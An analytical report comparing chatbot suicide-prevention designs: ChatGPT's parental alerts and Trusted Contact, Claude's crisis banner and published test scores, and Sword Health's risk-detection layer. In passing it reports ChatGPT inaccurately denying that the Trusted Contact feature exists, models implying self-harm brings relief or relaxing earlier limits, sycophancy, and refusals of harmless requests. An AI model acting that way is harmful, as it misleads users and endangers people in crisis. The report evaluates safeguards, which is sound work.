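Parental controls arrived in autumn 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can adjust the teenager's settings but can't read the conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that the company may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification if its systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. OpenAI shares only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe.

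The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers received no alerts about suicide or self-harm on more than a dozen new accounts and feared that the feature would give parents false confidence. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) adds that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Even if the alerts work better on established accounts, a parent who receives none can't tell whether the teenager is well or the system has missed something. OpenAI could help parents interpret the absence of alerts by publishing how many of the cases it later confirms as serious had triggered one.

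Parental alerts also depend on a parent being the right person to tell. In August 2025, OpenAI was exploring whether teenagers could name their own emergency contact, with parental oversight. The contact feature it later launched is only for adults.

### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature on 7 May 2026. Users aged 18 or over (19 in South Korea) can name one adult as their trusted contact in the app's settings. That adult receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. The feature is available on personal accounts in most countries, but not in ChatGPT's business or education workspaces.

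Once the contact has accepted, an alert goes through four stages:

1. Automated systems detect that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that indicates a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
3. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the conversation, usually, OpenAI hopes, in under an hour.
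4. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app.

The message names the user, says that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but doesn't quote the chat. It also warns that the system may have misread the situation and tells the contact that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe. The launch announcement described the trigger more broadly as self-harm, whereas OpenAI's later help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, refers only to suicide, so it is unclear to users whether self-injury without suicidal intent would count.

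Trusted Contact falls between a referral and a warm handoff. The contact reaches out first, so the suicidal person does not have to take what may be the hardest step. But the contact is usually not a clinician, may be asleep, and learns very little about the danger. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service. In August 2025 it raised the idea of a network of licensed professionals whom users could reach through ChatGPT, which would come closer to a warm handoff.

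Human review prevents some false alarms but delays alerts, and it needs enough reviewers. Suppose 1% of the roughly 1.2 million people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week had a trusted contact, and the system flagged them all. The team would have to assess 12,000 conversations a week, or about 71 an hour around the clock. The other 99% would still have no contact to alert. The 1% is a guess, and the real system should flag only the most serious cases, but wider adoption would require a much larger team. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

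### NPR's test

Four months after the launch, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) examined how people find out about Trusted Contact. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, used ChatGPT but had never received a notice about the feature, nor had her editor or several other users she asked. For the story, her colleague Megan Lim, who had never used the chatbot, created an account. The app prompted her to pick a voice but didn't mention Trusted Contact.

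Lim then asked about Trusted Contact directly. ChatGPT replied that it saw no such feature and suggested she might be thinking of another app. It agreed that the feature belonged to ChatGPT only after Chatterjee insisted, then explained that users had to turn it on in settings. OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that Trusted Contact was not yet available in voice mode, which may explain the denial, and that the company was working on it. Raila said that when someone types about suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact.

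One new account is a very small sample, and a written chat might have gone better, but the test still exposed a design problem. The feature does nothing until the contact accepts an invitation, which can take up to a week, so suggesting it to someone already in crisis is probably too late for that crisis. Prompting people to add a contact when they create an account would reach them earlier, much as a doctor's office asks new patients for an emergency contact.

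Raila said the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures. Even high adoption would show only that many people had signed up. On an NPR broadcast carried by Connecticut Public (2026), the host asked whether the feature was helping people at risk, and Chatterjee said nobody knew yet.

### What clinicians think of it

Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, praised the feature in OpenAI's announcement, arguing that choosing someone in advance makes it easier to reach out later and preserves the user's autonomy. His support is not independent, because his association had worked with OpenAI on the design. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now, has a more persuasive reason to think it could work. In focus groups she held before trying the feature, people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived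 attempts asked for something very similar, which they could set up "while they were thinking clearly". She found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset to follow.

Those people were already in peer support groups and knew how talking to someone could help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was thinking of people who have never told anyone. They often believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them, which may make it hard to name a friend when asked. A clinician can help a patient work through that belief and decide whom to choose, but Lockman doubts that a chatbot can. She still sees the feature as another chance to connect people with human support.

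Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, would ideally offer the trusted contact feature to all users before any emergency. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she also criticizes AI tools more broadly for not connecting people at risk with the right kind of help. The report is about Sophie Rottenberg. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to her, but it is unclear whether she called.

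Sophie's case fits Lockman's worry. The feature would have helped only if she had agreed in advance to let a parent or friend find out, but she was hiding her suicidal thoughts even from her therapist.

### Consent, privacy and the risk of silence

Trusted Contact requires consent from both the user and the contact. The user chooses the contact, who can refuse, and either can end the arrangement at any time. The user also gets a warning before anyone is told. According to the help page, if that warning doesn't appear, OpenAI won't send the conversation for human review or notify the contact. Few chatbot users are told this clearly whether a person is about to read their conversation.

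A user who agreed to alerts while calm might object to one during a crisis. OpenAI does not describe any way to veto an alert once the warning appears, or say whether removing the contact during the review would stop it. It also does not mention telling the user what the reviewers decided, so the user may be left anxious and unsure whether the contact has received the message.

Withholding the transcript protects privacy, but the message still reveals what may be the user's most closely guarded secret. The contact's reaction depends on who they are, and a partner who seemed safe when chosen may not be safe months later. OpenAI advises users to talk with the person before sending an invitation, which lets them agree on what help would look like. The contact also gives up some privacy, because OpenAI receives their name and email address before they have agreed to anything. In countries that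 require a legal basis for using these details, OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interests".

The greatest danger may be that people stop telling ChatGPT the truth. After seeing the warning once, a user knows roughly what triggered it and can choose milder words next time. Secret monitoring would avoid this problem at first, but it would betray users' trust, and they would soon find out. Keeping the feature voluntary limits the damage because adults who never enrol don't have to worry about an alert going to a friend or relative. Teenagers with linked accounts have less control. OpenAI could measure the effect by checking whether people disclose less after they enrol or after a first alert, but it has published no such comparison.

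### Referral to the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, and this still appears to be its policy for adults. The company has since changed its rules for referring cases of violence against others. In June 2025, it banned the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but did not inform the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan. After the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had loosened its criteria. Reviewers can now refer a case even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack.

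Her letter did not extend this to suicide. In April 2026 OpenAI again described notifying the police when a risk to others was imminent and credible, and listed crisis resources and alerts to family or friends as its responses to self-harm. But neither document repeated the earlier assurance that self-harm cases would not be referred to the police. On the help page for Trusted Contact, OpenAI also reserves the right to share information related to trusted contacts with authorities where necessary for safety. A suicidal user who also talks about hurting someone else could meet the looser criteria for violence.

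OpenAI's position on minors is less settled. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought it might be "reasonable" to alert the authorities when minors express suicidal intent. But Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* recounts the company's argument that officers who arrive unannounced can distress a young person. The argument looks convenient because OpenAI was defending its decision not to report the shooter. It is stronger when the young person the officers would visit is the only one at risk.

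OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) noted that the company gave no breakdown. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reported that a fuller Community Safety Report is due in 2027. If OpenAI still keeps self-harm cases out of police referrals, it could say so in that report and list the number of such referrals as zero. People who avoid crisis lines for fear of a police visit would then have firmer assurance than an August 2025 statement about what the company was "currently" doing.

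## Claude: a crisis banner and test results published before release

Claude is a general assistant made by the US company Anthropic. When a conversation on claude.ai, the consumer version, suggests that someone may be suicidal, a banner with crisis resources appears and Claude keeps responding. The user can ignore the banner, and Anthropic's published crisis protocol doesn't mention alerting a parent or friend, as ChatGPT can. Anthropic also tests how each new model handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, and publishes the scores.

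### How the banner works

Anthropic described its design in a December 2025 post, *Protecting the well-being of our users*. Claude's replies depend partly on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers during training. To decide which answers are appropriate, Anthropic uses people's feedback on replies, material it generates to reflect the character it wants Claude to have, and advice from its own experts. On claude.ai, Claude also receives a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation and includes guidance on sensitive subjects.

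The banner appears when a separate classifier detects possible suicidal ideation in a conversation. The classifier also flags fiction centred on suicide or self-harm and, according to Anthropic's protocol, requests for advice on helping someone else in distress. A suicidal user who claims to be inventing a character, as Adam Raine did, should therefore still see the banner.

Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a help page for users, explains that the company would rather show the banner unnecessarily than miss someone who needs it. A low threshold makes sense because a false alarm takes a few seconds of the user's time. But neither the post nor the protocol gives the classifier's sensitivity or specificity. The protocol mentions regular evaluations but doesn't give their results, so outsiders can't tell how many people at risk never see a banner.

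Three outside organisations help with the crisis resources:

- ThroughLine maintains a directory of verified helplines in more than 170 countries, from which the banner offers services near the user. It also advised Anthropic on empathetic replies.
- Koko, a nonprofit, provides a free digital safety plan that takes about five minutes to write.
- The International Association for Suicide Prevention is gathering advice for Anthropic from clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts themselves.

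The safety plan gives users something to do besides calling a number, though they write it without a clinician. The help page recommends that users write one when they feel steadier, but the banner tends to appear when someone is upset. Anthropic could also suggest the plan at a calmer moment.

### A banner compared with an alert

A banner leaves every decision to the user. Anthropic tells users that a detection system separate from Claude triggered it, that how they respond won't affect their account, and that neither the helplines nor Koko receive any of the conversation. On its help page, Anthropic also explains that helplines generally keep calls confidential unless a responder sees an immediate and serious risk. Someone who fears a police visit has less reason to hide their thoughts from Claude than from a chatbot that might alert a relative. Anthropic doesn't explain on the page whether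 its staff may read a flagged conversation, which the same person would probably want to know.

A person who dismisses the banner may get no help from anyone. After the banner appears, it doesn't reappear for about two hours, during which a user could go from passively wishing to be dead to planning suicide. During that time, Claude has to recognise the change and urge the person towards help in its own replies. Because Anthropic promises privacy, the helpline knows nothing about the chat, so even a user who follows the banner gets a referral rather than a warm handoff and has to tell the whole story again.

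When a concern reaches Anthropic by another route, such as a report from a worried friend, Anthropic follows a separate procedure and assesses how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is. The protocol doesn't list what Anthropic might do next, and it doesn't describe a similar assessment for cases that the classifier finds. A friend's report could therefore receive closer attention than what the user wrote.

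### Why Claude stays in the conversation

Some designs stop the conversation and show a crisis line, the remedy the Raines' lawyers favour. This guarantees that the chatbot won't say anything harmful in its next reply. Anthropic instead designs Claude to remain supportive while encouraging the user to contact other people. According to its protocol, this is based on crisis intervention approaches that try to reduce isolation, help people manage their emotions and make sure they feel heard.

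However, a chatbot that keeps talking has many more chances to make a mistake, so whether Anthropic made a good choice depends on how well Claude behaves over a long exchange.

Claude.ai is for adults. If a user mentions being under 18, Anthropic's classifiers flag the account for review, and the company disables the account after confirming that the user is a minor. A suicidal 16-year-old who gave their age could lose access to the conversation at a dangerous moment. The post doesn't describe any different treatment for minors in crisis.

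### The December 2025 tests

Anthropic tested its models on single messages, multi-turn conversations and real conversations that had already gone wrong. It left out the system prompt to see how the models behaved without it.

| Test | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate replies to single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0% | 0.075% | 0.075% |
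| Appropriate responses in multi-turn conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Appropriate continuations of troubled conversations | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Anthropic wrote the single messages itself. Some came from imaginary users in crisis who wanted details of self-harm methods, and others were harmless, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. The harmless ones matter because a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing to discuss suicide at all. Anthropic didn't publish the sample size, but a refusal rate of 0.075% is about one in 1,330, so the test probably included at least that many replies.

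Opus 4.1 passed the single-message tests 97% of the time, and those scores alone make it look nearly as safe as its successor. In multi-turn conversations, however, it responded appropriately in just over half the scenarios. The multi-turn tests checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions, offered resources without being overbearing, and avoided both refusing too much and revealing too much.

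The last test comes closest to the failure alleged in the Raine case. Anthropic took conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles that users had shared through a feedback button. Older models had handled some of them badly. Anthropic then had a newer model continue the conversations from the middle. This technique, called prefilling, is demanding because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Opus 4.5 recovered far more often than Opus 4.1, which is good evidence that training can make a model less likely to repeat earlier mistakes. However, the conversations aren't a representative sample, because few people in crisis press a feedback button.

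Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of the older conversations, compared with 37% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Anthropic hadn't selected conversations with bad replies, so many may have needed no correction. The company still acknowledged significant room for improvement. It suggested that the results reflected a tradeoff, since it had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus. A warm model that rarely disagrees could fail to challenge a user convinced that their family would be better off without them.

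### The system prompt's effect in September 2026

Opus 4.5 was already in use by the time of the December post. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks dated 1 September, reports tests from before the model's release. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with claude.ai's system prompt and with no system prompt, which is how other companies receive it through the API, the interface for building Claude into their own products.

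For the multi-turn test, Anthropic's policy experts wrote a description of each simulated user's persona, aims and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then played the user. A conversation passed only if Claude behaved appropriately throughout, according to a rubric for suicide and self-harm. The card doesn't identify who or what applied the rubric.

| Model | Passed without a system prompt | Passed with claude.ai's system prompt |
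|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | Not available on claude.ai |

The margins of error make it possible to estimate the number of conversations, which Anthropic doesn't state. If they are 95% confidence intervals, like those in the December post, then for a pass rate *p*:

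*number of conversations ≈ 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²*

For Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, this gives about 47. With roughly 50 conversations, a score of 94% means about three failures. Fable 5's perfect score is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, so the table doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is worse than Fable 5 on claude.ai. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the four-point difference between them shows how much such scores can vary by chance.

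The system prompt prevented most of the failures in long conversations, an effect much too large to be chance. It also raised Fable 5.1's score on risky single messages from 99.3% to 100% across seven languages. Refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.45%, or about one in 220, which is a small drawback by comparison.

But the improvement depends on an instruction that companies using the API have to write themselves. The protocol also describes automatic detection only in Anthropic's consumer app, so a companion chatbot built on Claude might have neither the instruction nor the banner. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress. eSafety's guidance recommends having the safest settings on by default. Anthropic could supply the crisis instruction as a default and let developers change it, since a hospital or a novelist's writing tool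 may need a different one.

### A weakness found before launch

Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations. They found that the new model was more likely than Mythos 5 to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, as a QPR gatekeeper would, and to distinguish them from urges to self-harm without intent to die. It didn't promise that crisis lines would never contact emergency services.

They also found that the model sometimes implied self-harm was a valid way of coping because it could bring relief. At other times it reinforced users' fears about seeking help or dwelt on their bad experiences with crisis services. These remarks appeared in replies that also discouraged self-harm and recommended human support, so a test that checked only for a referral would have passed those replies.

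Before launch, Anthropic changed the system prompt to steer Claude away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user describes it that way first. This counts as prevention, but it only partly solved the problem, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The card's section on self-harm sets no minimum score a model must reach, so it is hard to say what result would have delayed the launch.

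Across several subjects, reviewers still saw the model relax limits it had set earlier in a conversation. Anthropic considers this an area for improvement.

### Are the models getting safer?

Opus 4.5 scored 86% in December 2025 and Fable 5.1 scored 60% in September 2026, both without a system prompt, but the two scores may not measure the same thing. Anthropic warns that scores for older models can differ between cards because it updates its tests.

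One such update seems to have affected scores a great deal. *Section 8*, an online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 94% in multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, against 64% for Opus 4.6. It links the improvement to updated graders that checked for crisis referrals and for concerns about the role an AI should play. A model's score can change by many points when the definition of a good reply changes.

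Some of the later decline was probably real. In June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had regressed in how they discussed suicide and self-harm. It reported that updates to claude.ai's system prompt had largely dealt with these regressions and some child safety problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after Fable 5.1's, describes mental health results comparable to Opus 5's. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

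Comparisons within a card are much more reliable, because Anthropic gives several models the same version of the test. But the September table contains no model from 2025. If Anthropic kept one old model and a fixed set of conversations in every card, readers could separate changes in Claude from changes in the test. Anthropic would have to keep those conversations out of training, or the scores would rise as the model learned the answers.

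Anthropic also decides which tests to report. The self-harm section of the September card has no results for continuing troubled conversations, the test on which Opus 4.1 scored 36%. There may be a good technical reason, but readers can no longer see whether the newer models are as good as Opus 4.5 at recovering from a bad start. To its credit, Anthropic publishes unflattering results, including the 54% for Mythos 5 and its experts' criticisms, when it could have reported only the single-message scores.

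### What outsiders can check

Anthropic publishes claude.ai's system prompts, so a researcher can use one with the model through the API to approximate the consumer version. It has also released Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays out a worrying scenario with the model under test and another grades the transcript. Anyone can use Petri to repeat Anthropic's comparison of sycophancy in different companies' models.

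Repeating the self-harm tests is harder because the December post and the September card describe the kinds of message and conversation but omit the full set of prompts, the simulated users' instructions and the complete rubric. An outsider who writes a similar test and gets a different score can't tell whether the model or the test is responsible. The difference between the API and the consumer apps is also difficult to study from outside. When Transluce, a research organisation, studied it in 2026, it had privileged access from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

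The classifier is even harder to examine. Without Anthropic's help, a researcher would have to type messages into claude.ai and watch for the banner. Because the banner stays hidden for about two hours after each appearance, one account could record no more than about 12 detections a day.

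## An added safety layer: detecting risk, checking it and guiding the reply

A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model usually can't retrain the model and may not get the safeguards in that firm's own app, but it can put a safety layer around the model. Sword Health, which markets AI mental health support to employers and health plans, described one in 2026. Sword's layer changes what the chatbot writes next, whereas ChatGPT's alerts bring in another person and Claude's banner appears beside the conversation.

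### From a message to a guided reply

Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, divide the work among three components:

1. A classifier reads the user's latest message together with the whole conversation so far and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others. It is a small model, tuned to miss as little as possible, so it can't trigger an escalation by itself.
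2. A "pass-gate" checks each flag. This is a larger model, GPT-5-chat, with a written policy for telling current danger from metaphors, exaggeration, academic discussion and accounts of the past.
3. If the gate confirms the risk, the layer adds a clinical protocol to the chatbot's instructions before it replies.

Suppose a user, Tom, tells a chatbot that he is drowning in work. The classifier should label this safe, because its training covers such metaphors. A few messages later, Tom writes that the family runs better without him now that his sister looks after their father. Then he mentions giving away his concert tickets because he won't be around in the autumn. The last message could be about a holiday, but after the one about his family it could also mean that he is considering suicide, so the classifier flags it.

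Tom has not stated any intent, but he is talking about the future and isn't using a figure of speech. The gate's policy treats indirect statements like this as ambiguous, so the chatbot is told to find out more before escalating. It asks Tom directly whether he is thinking about suicide. If he answers that he is moving abroad, the conversation can go back to his job.

Instead, Tom replies that he thinks about it most nights but has no plan. The classifier flags this message too, the gate confirms the risk, and the chatbot receives the full protocol for self-harm. It should acknowledge what he said, express concern without judging him or minimizing what he said, and continue the conversation. If he seems to be in imminent danger, it should encourage him to contact a service such as 988. The layer keeps this guidance for the following messages so the chatbot does not drop the subject or restart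 the protocol with each message.

Tom is at level 2 on the Columbia scale, but Sword's layer has only one category for self-harm, so the chatbot itself has to judge how urgent his case is. The clinician-developed protocol in *Risk and Refusal* (2026) has three levels of concern, each with its own instructions. At the highest level, the model must write only a brief reply that directs the user to human help, and must not attempt counselling. The chatbot then has fewer chances to make a mistake than under Sword's protocol, but it also provides less company.

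### Why the layer reads the history and checks twice

*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested three open-source mental health chatbots. When a single message mentioned suicide directly, they gave crisis resources in 85% to 92% of cases, but all three failed in simulated conversations where the user disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several messages. In one conversation, the user said everyone would be better off without them, and the chatbot replied that such feelings were painful and understandable. Each reply sounded kind, but together the replies validated the user's hopelessness.

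*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, February 2026) describes the method that lets Sword's classifier take context into account. Clinical experts helped write about 300 scenarios, and AI models acted them out. The model that had played the patients then labelled each of 5,812 user messages in light of the whole conversation. The "safe" examples include passive thoughts of suicide when the person also has strong reasons to live. This is a sensible way to avoid needless alarms, but it means the classifier may leave the reply unchanged for some people at level 1 of the Columbia scale.

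The second check removes false alarms, at the risk of also dismissing real ones. Areias and colleagues measured both effects on single messages from two public datasets:

| Dataset | Sensitivity, classifier alone | Sensitivity with the gate | Specificity, classifier alone | Specificity with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 (prompts written by people) | 88.8% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 98.4% |
| CRADLE Bench (mental health posts from Reddit) | 89.0% | 88.1% | 92.5% | 94.1% |

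The gate dismissed only about one in a hundred correct flags. It also removed 84% of the false alarms on the Aegis prompts, but just 21% on the Reddit posts. The Reddit posts are closer to what people tell a mental health chatbot, so the 21% figure is probably the better guide to how the gate would perform there.

A gate can't recover a case that the classifier missed, and it can wrongly dismiss one that the classifier caught. *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* (2026) describes Anian, a system that instead rates risk from both the user's words and their voice and acts on the higher rating, so a calm voice can't cancel an alarming message. Its text analysis uses explicit rules to filter out idioms, quotations and remarks about other people. Taking the higher rating protects against missed cases but lets through false alarms from both detectors.

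### One conversation, with and without the layer

To test the layer, Areias and colleagues turned narratives from CRADLE Bench into 200 patient profiles. The narratives were split equally among safe situations, self-harm and harm to others. An AI model played each patient in conversation with two chatbots, GPT-5-chat and the open-source Qwen3.5-27B.

Every conversation began with the layer on. When the layer first confirmed a risk, the researchers split the conversation into two versions, one that continued with the protocol and one without it. Because the versions were identical up to that point, the researchers could compare how each chatbot handled the same disclosure with and without the protocol. If the layer never confirmed a risk, the two versions were identical throughout, so the researchers discarded the duplicate, which left 662 transcripts in total.

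Five licensed psychologists with more than six years' experience rated the conversations, without knowing that the study compared two conditions. At least three of the five read each conversation. If even one marked a message as risky, the conversation counted as risky.

This design isolates the protocol's effect well, but its main weakness is the simulated patients. The researchers instructed them to share what was in their backstories, whereas Sophie Rottenberg hid her suicidal thoughts from her own therapist. GPT-5-chat both wrote the backstories and served as the gate, so the patients may have described risk in ways that the gate could easily recognise.

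### How well the layer found risk

Areias and colleagues measured detection on the 400 transcripts with the layer on, of which 264 were risky and 136 safe. Per conversation, sensitivity was 0.92 and specificity 0.85, so the layer missed 21 risky conversations and wrongly flagged about 20 safe ones.

Per message, specificity rose to 0.96 but sensitivity fell to 0.57. Much of the difference comes from timing, because a layer that reacts two messages late still gets credit for the conversation. The researchers compared the layer's first flag with the first message that any psychologist marked as risky:

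| When the layer first flagged risk | Risky conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before any psychologist | 5 | 2% |
| At the same message | 146 | 55% |
| One message later | 37 | 14% |
| Two or more messages later | 55 | 21% |
| Never | 21 | 8% |

In more than a third of risky conversations, the chatbot answered at least one worrying message without the protocol before the layer reacted. For someone moving quickly towards an attempt, those replies may matter most. But the comparison was hard on the layer, which had to match the quickest of at least three psychologists. When more than one psychologist found a conversation risky, they chose the same starting message only 61% of the time, so many of them would also have been "late" by this measure.

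The 20 or so false alarms were all for harm to others. The layer never labelled a conversation as self-harm when the psychologists had not. Areias and colleagues give this perfect specificity a confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00, which is too narrow. They calculated it by resampling their own data, and resampling data with no errors always gives no errors. With zero errors in 252 conversations, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

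The results also depend on counting a conversation as risky if even one psychologist was concerned. When the researchers required a majority, sensitivity rose to 0.98 but specificity fell to 0.70, because the layer had flagged many conversations that worried only one or two raters. Detection did not fall measurably in longer conversations, though only 47 conversations reached 19 turns.

### How the replies changed

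The psychologists sorted each chatbot's handling of risk into four categories. The percentages below are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences between raters and between conversations.

| Response to risk | GPT-5-chat alone | GPT-5-chat with the layer | Qwen3.5-27B alone | Qwen3.5-27B with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | 62.9% | 88.5% | 28.3% | 87.5% |
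| Too weak | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
| None, or harmful | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Too strong | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |

Without the protocol, the chatbots rarely ignored a risk. They usually detected some risk but did too little about it, for example by mentioning general resources when the user needed a specific next step, or by returning too soon to ordinary conversation. The protocol addresses that failure. It brought a weak model and a stronger one to almost the same level, which helps developers who use cheaper open models.

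The size of the gain is less certain than it appears in the table. The plausible range is 7 to 50 percentage points for GPT-5-chat and 39 to 74 for Qwen, so there is little doubt that Qwen improved by a large amount.

The psychologists often disagreed about what counted as proper escalation. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.79 on whether a conversation contained risk but only 0.43 on whether the chatbot had escalated properly. Areias and colleagues regard such disagreement as a normal part of clinical judgement. Even if it is, five other psychologists could have produced noticeably different percentages.

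OpenAI had scored what appears to be the same version of GPT-5 at 91% compliance on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The psychologists' estimate of 62.9% without the layer isn't directly comparable, because Sword used a different rubric and its conversations included threats to other people. Still, a developer who read only OpenAI's figure might have concluded that the model needed no extra layer.

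Nine of the study's ten authors work for Sword Health, and the tenth has received an honorarium from the company. Some of the people who built the layer also developed the rating scheme, so a reply that followed the protocol was likely to score well. Each psychologist also rated both versions of a conversation and might have recognised the protocol's style. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't check whether this happened.

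The experiment also lacks a comparison with a chatbot that has the protocol in its instructions from the first message. Anthropic's permanent system prompt, which needs no detector to trigger it, raised Fable 5.1's pass rate from 60% to 94%. If a permanent protocol worked as well here, an operator would not need the classifier or the gate. Areias and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which prompts alone left more than a third of replies inappropriate, but a permanent protocol still needs to be tested on the same conversations.

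The layer's last step is a prompt, and with it a general-purpose model escalated properly in nearly nine cases out of ten. This finding from Sword Health's research is hard to reconcile with its marketing. *Beyond Prompting* (May 2026), the company's paper for buyers, warned that no amount of prompting can override a model's basic training.

Nobody has yet reported how this layer performs with real users. The study also tested the models without the extra safeguards of a consumer app, and the layer might add less in an app that has them. Sword has published the transcripts but not the code or the exact classifier. The earlier MindGuard classifiers are open, so outsiders can test those.

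### The same accuracy among a million people

In Sword's test, about 92% of the conversations that the layer flagged were risky. That figure depends on the mix of conversations, two-thirds of which were risky. In the earlier example of a million chatbot users, only 1,500 were at risk, so most of the same layer's flags would be wrong:

| | Specificity 0.85 | Specificity 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk, flagged | 1,380 | 1,380 |
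| People at risk, missed | 120 | 120 |
| Other people, flagged | 149,775 | 19,970 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| False alarms for each correct flag | 109 | 14 |

For illustration, the calculation applies per-conversation rates to people. Sensitivity is 0.92 throughout the table, and the specificity of 0.98 is about what the layer achieved on the Aegis prompts.

The table is too pessimistic in one respect. Sword's safe conversations came from mental health narratives, so they were harder to classify than a request for a recipe. The false alarms also concerned harm to others. For self-harm alone, a false alarm rate at the upper limit of 1.2% would give a positive predictive value of about 10%.

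It is too optimistic in another respect, because many people have more than one conversation a week. If errors are independent and specificity is 0.85, someone who had ten harmless conversations would have an 80% chance of at least one false alarm. At a specificity of 0.98, the chance would be 18%.

The layer suits a mental health service much better. If one user in ten were at risk, the original specificity of 0.85 would give a positive predictive value of about 40%. An operator therefore can't assume that a vendor's precision figure will hold for its own users.

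### Matching the response to the cost of a false alarm

A positive predictive value of 0.9% sounds useless, but it may be good enough if the response is cheap. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* argues for judging a model by its net benefit, which sets the value of helping people at risk against the cost of intervening with everyone else. A response is worthwhile when:

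*PPV × benefit to a person at risk > (1 − PPV) × harm to a person flagged by mistake*

The ratios in this table are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the response:

| Response | Benefit compared with harm | Lowest worthwhile PPV | Worthwhile at 0.9%? | Worthwhile at 6.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kind, direct question | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger reads the conversation | 50 to 1 | 2% | No | Yes |
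| A call to a relative | 5 to 1 | 17% | No | No |

If Tom isn't suicidal, a question about it takes him a few seconds to answer. But if someone calls a relative, his family will learn that he was thought to be at risk, which he can't undo, and he could stop confiding in chatbots for good. A call is also less certain to help, because the relative may be unavailable, unhelpful or part of the problem.

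Asking directly also gives the system better information. According to the systematic review *Association Between Suicide-Related Outcomes and Primary Care Outpatient Visits*, people are less likely to discuss suicidal thoughts when nobody asks them directly. If Tom says yes, the system can base its next decision on his own statement instead of a guess about concert tickets. An operator can then reserve the call for people who have confirmed a serious and immediate danger, among whom false alarms should be much rarer.

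Medicine already uses this reasoning. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, cite an economic study of US primary care in which safety planning with follow-up phone calls was cost-effective if the positive predictive value for suicide attempts was at least 0.8%. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more expensive, needed at least 1.7%. A chatbot's operator can't copy these thresholds, because they concern future attempts and treatment by health services, but there too the more expensive response needed a more accurate flag. Spittal and colleagues, who are far more sceptical about prediction, also want hospitals to ask whether an intervention's intrusiveness and burden are in proportion to its benefits.

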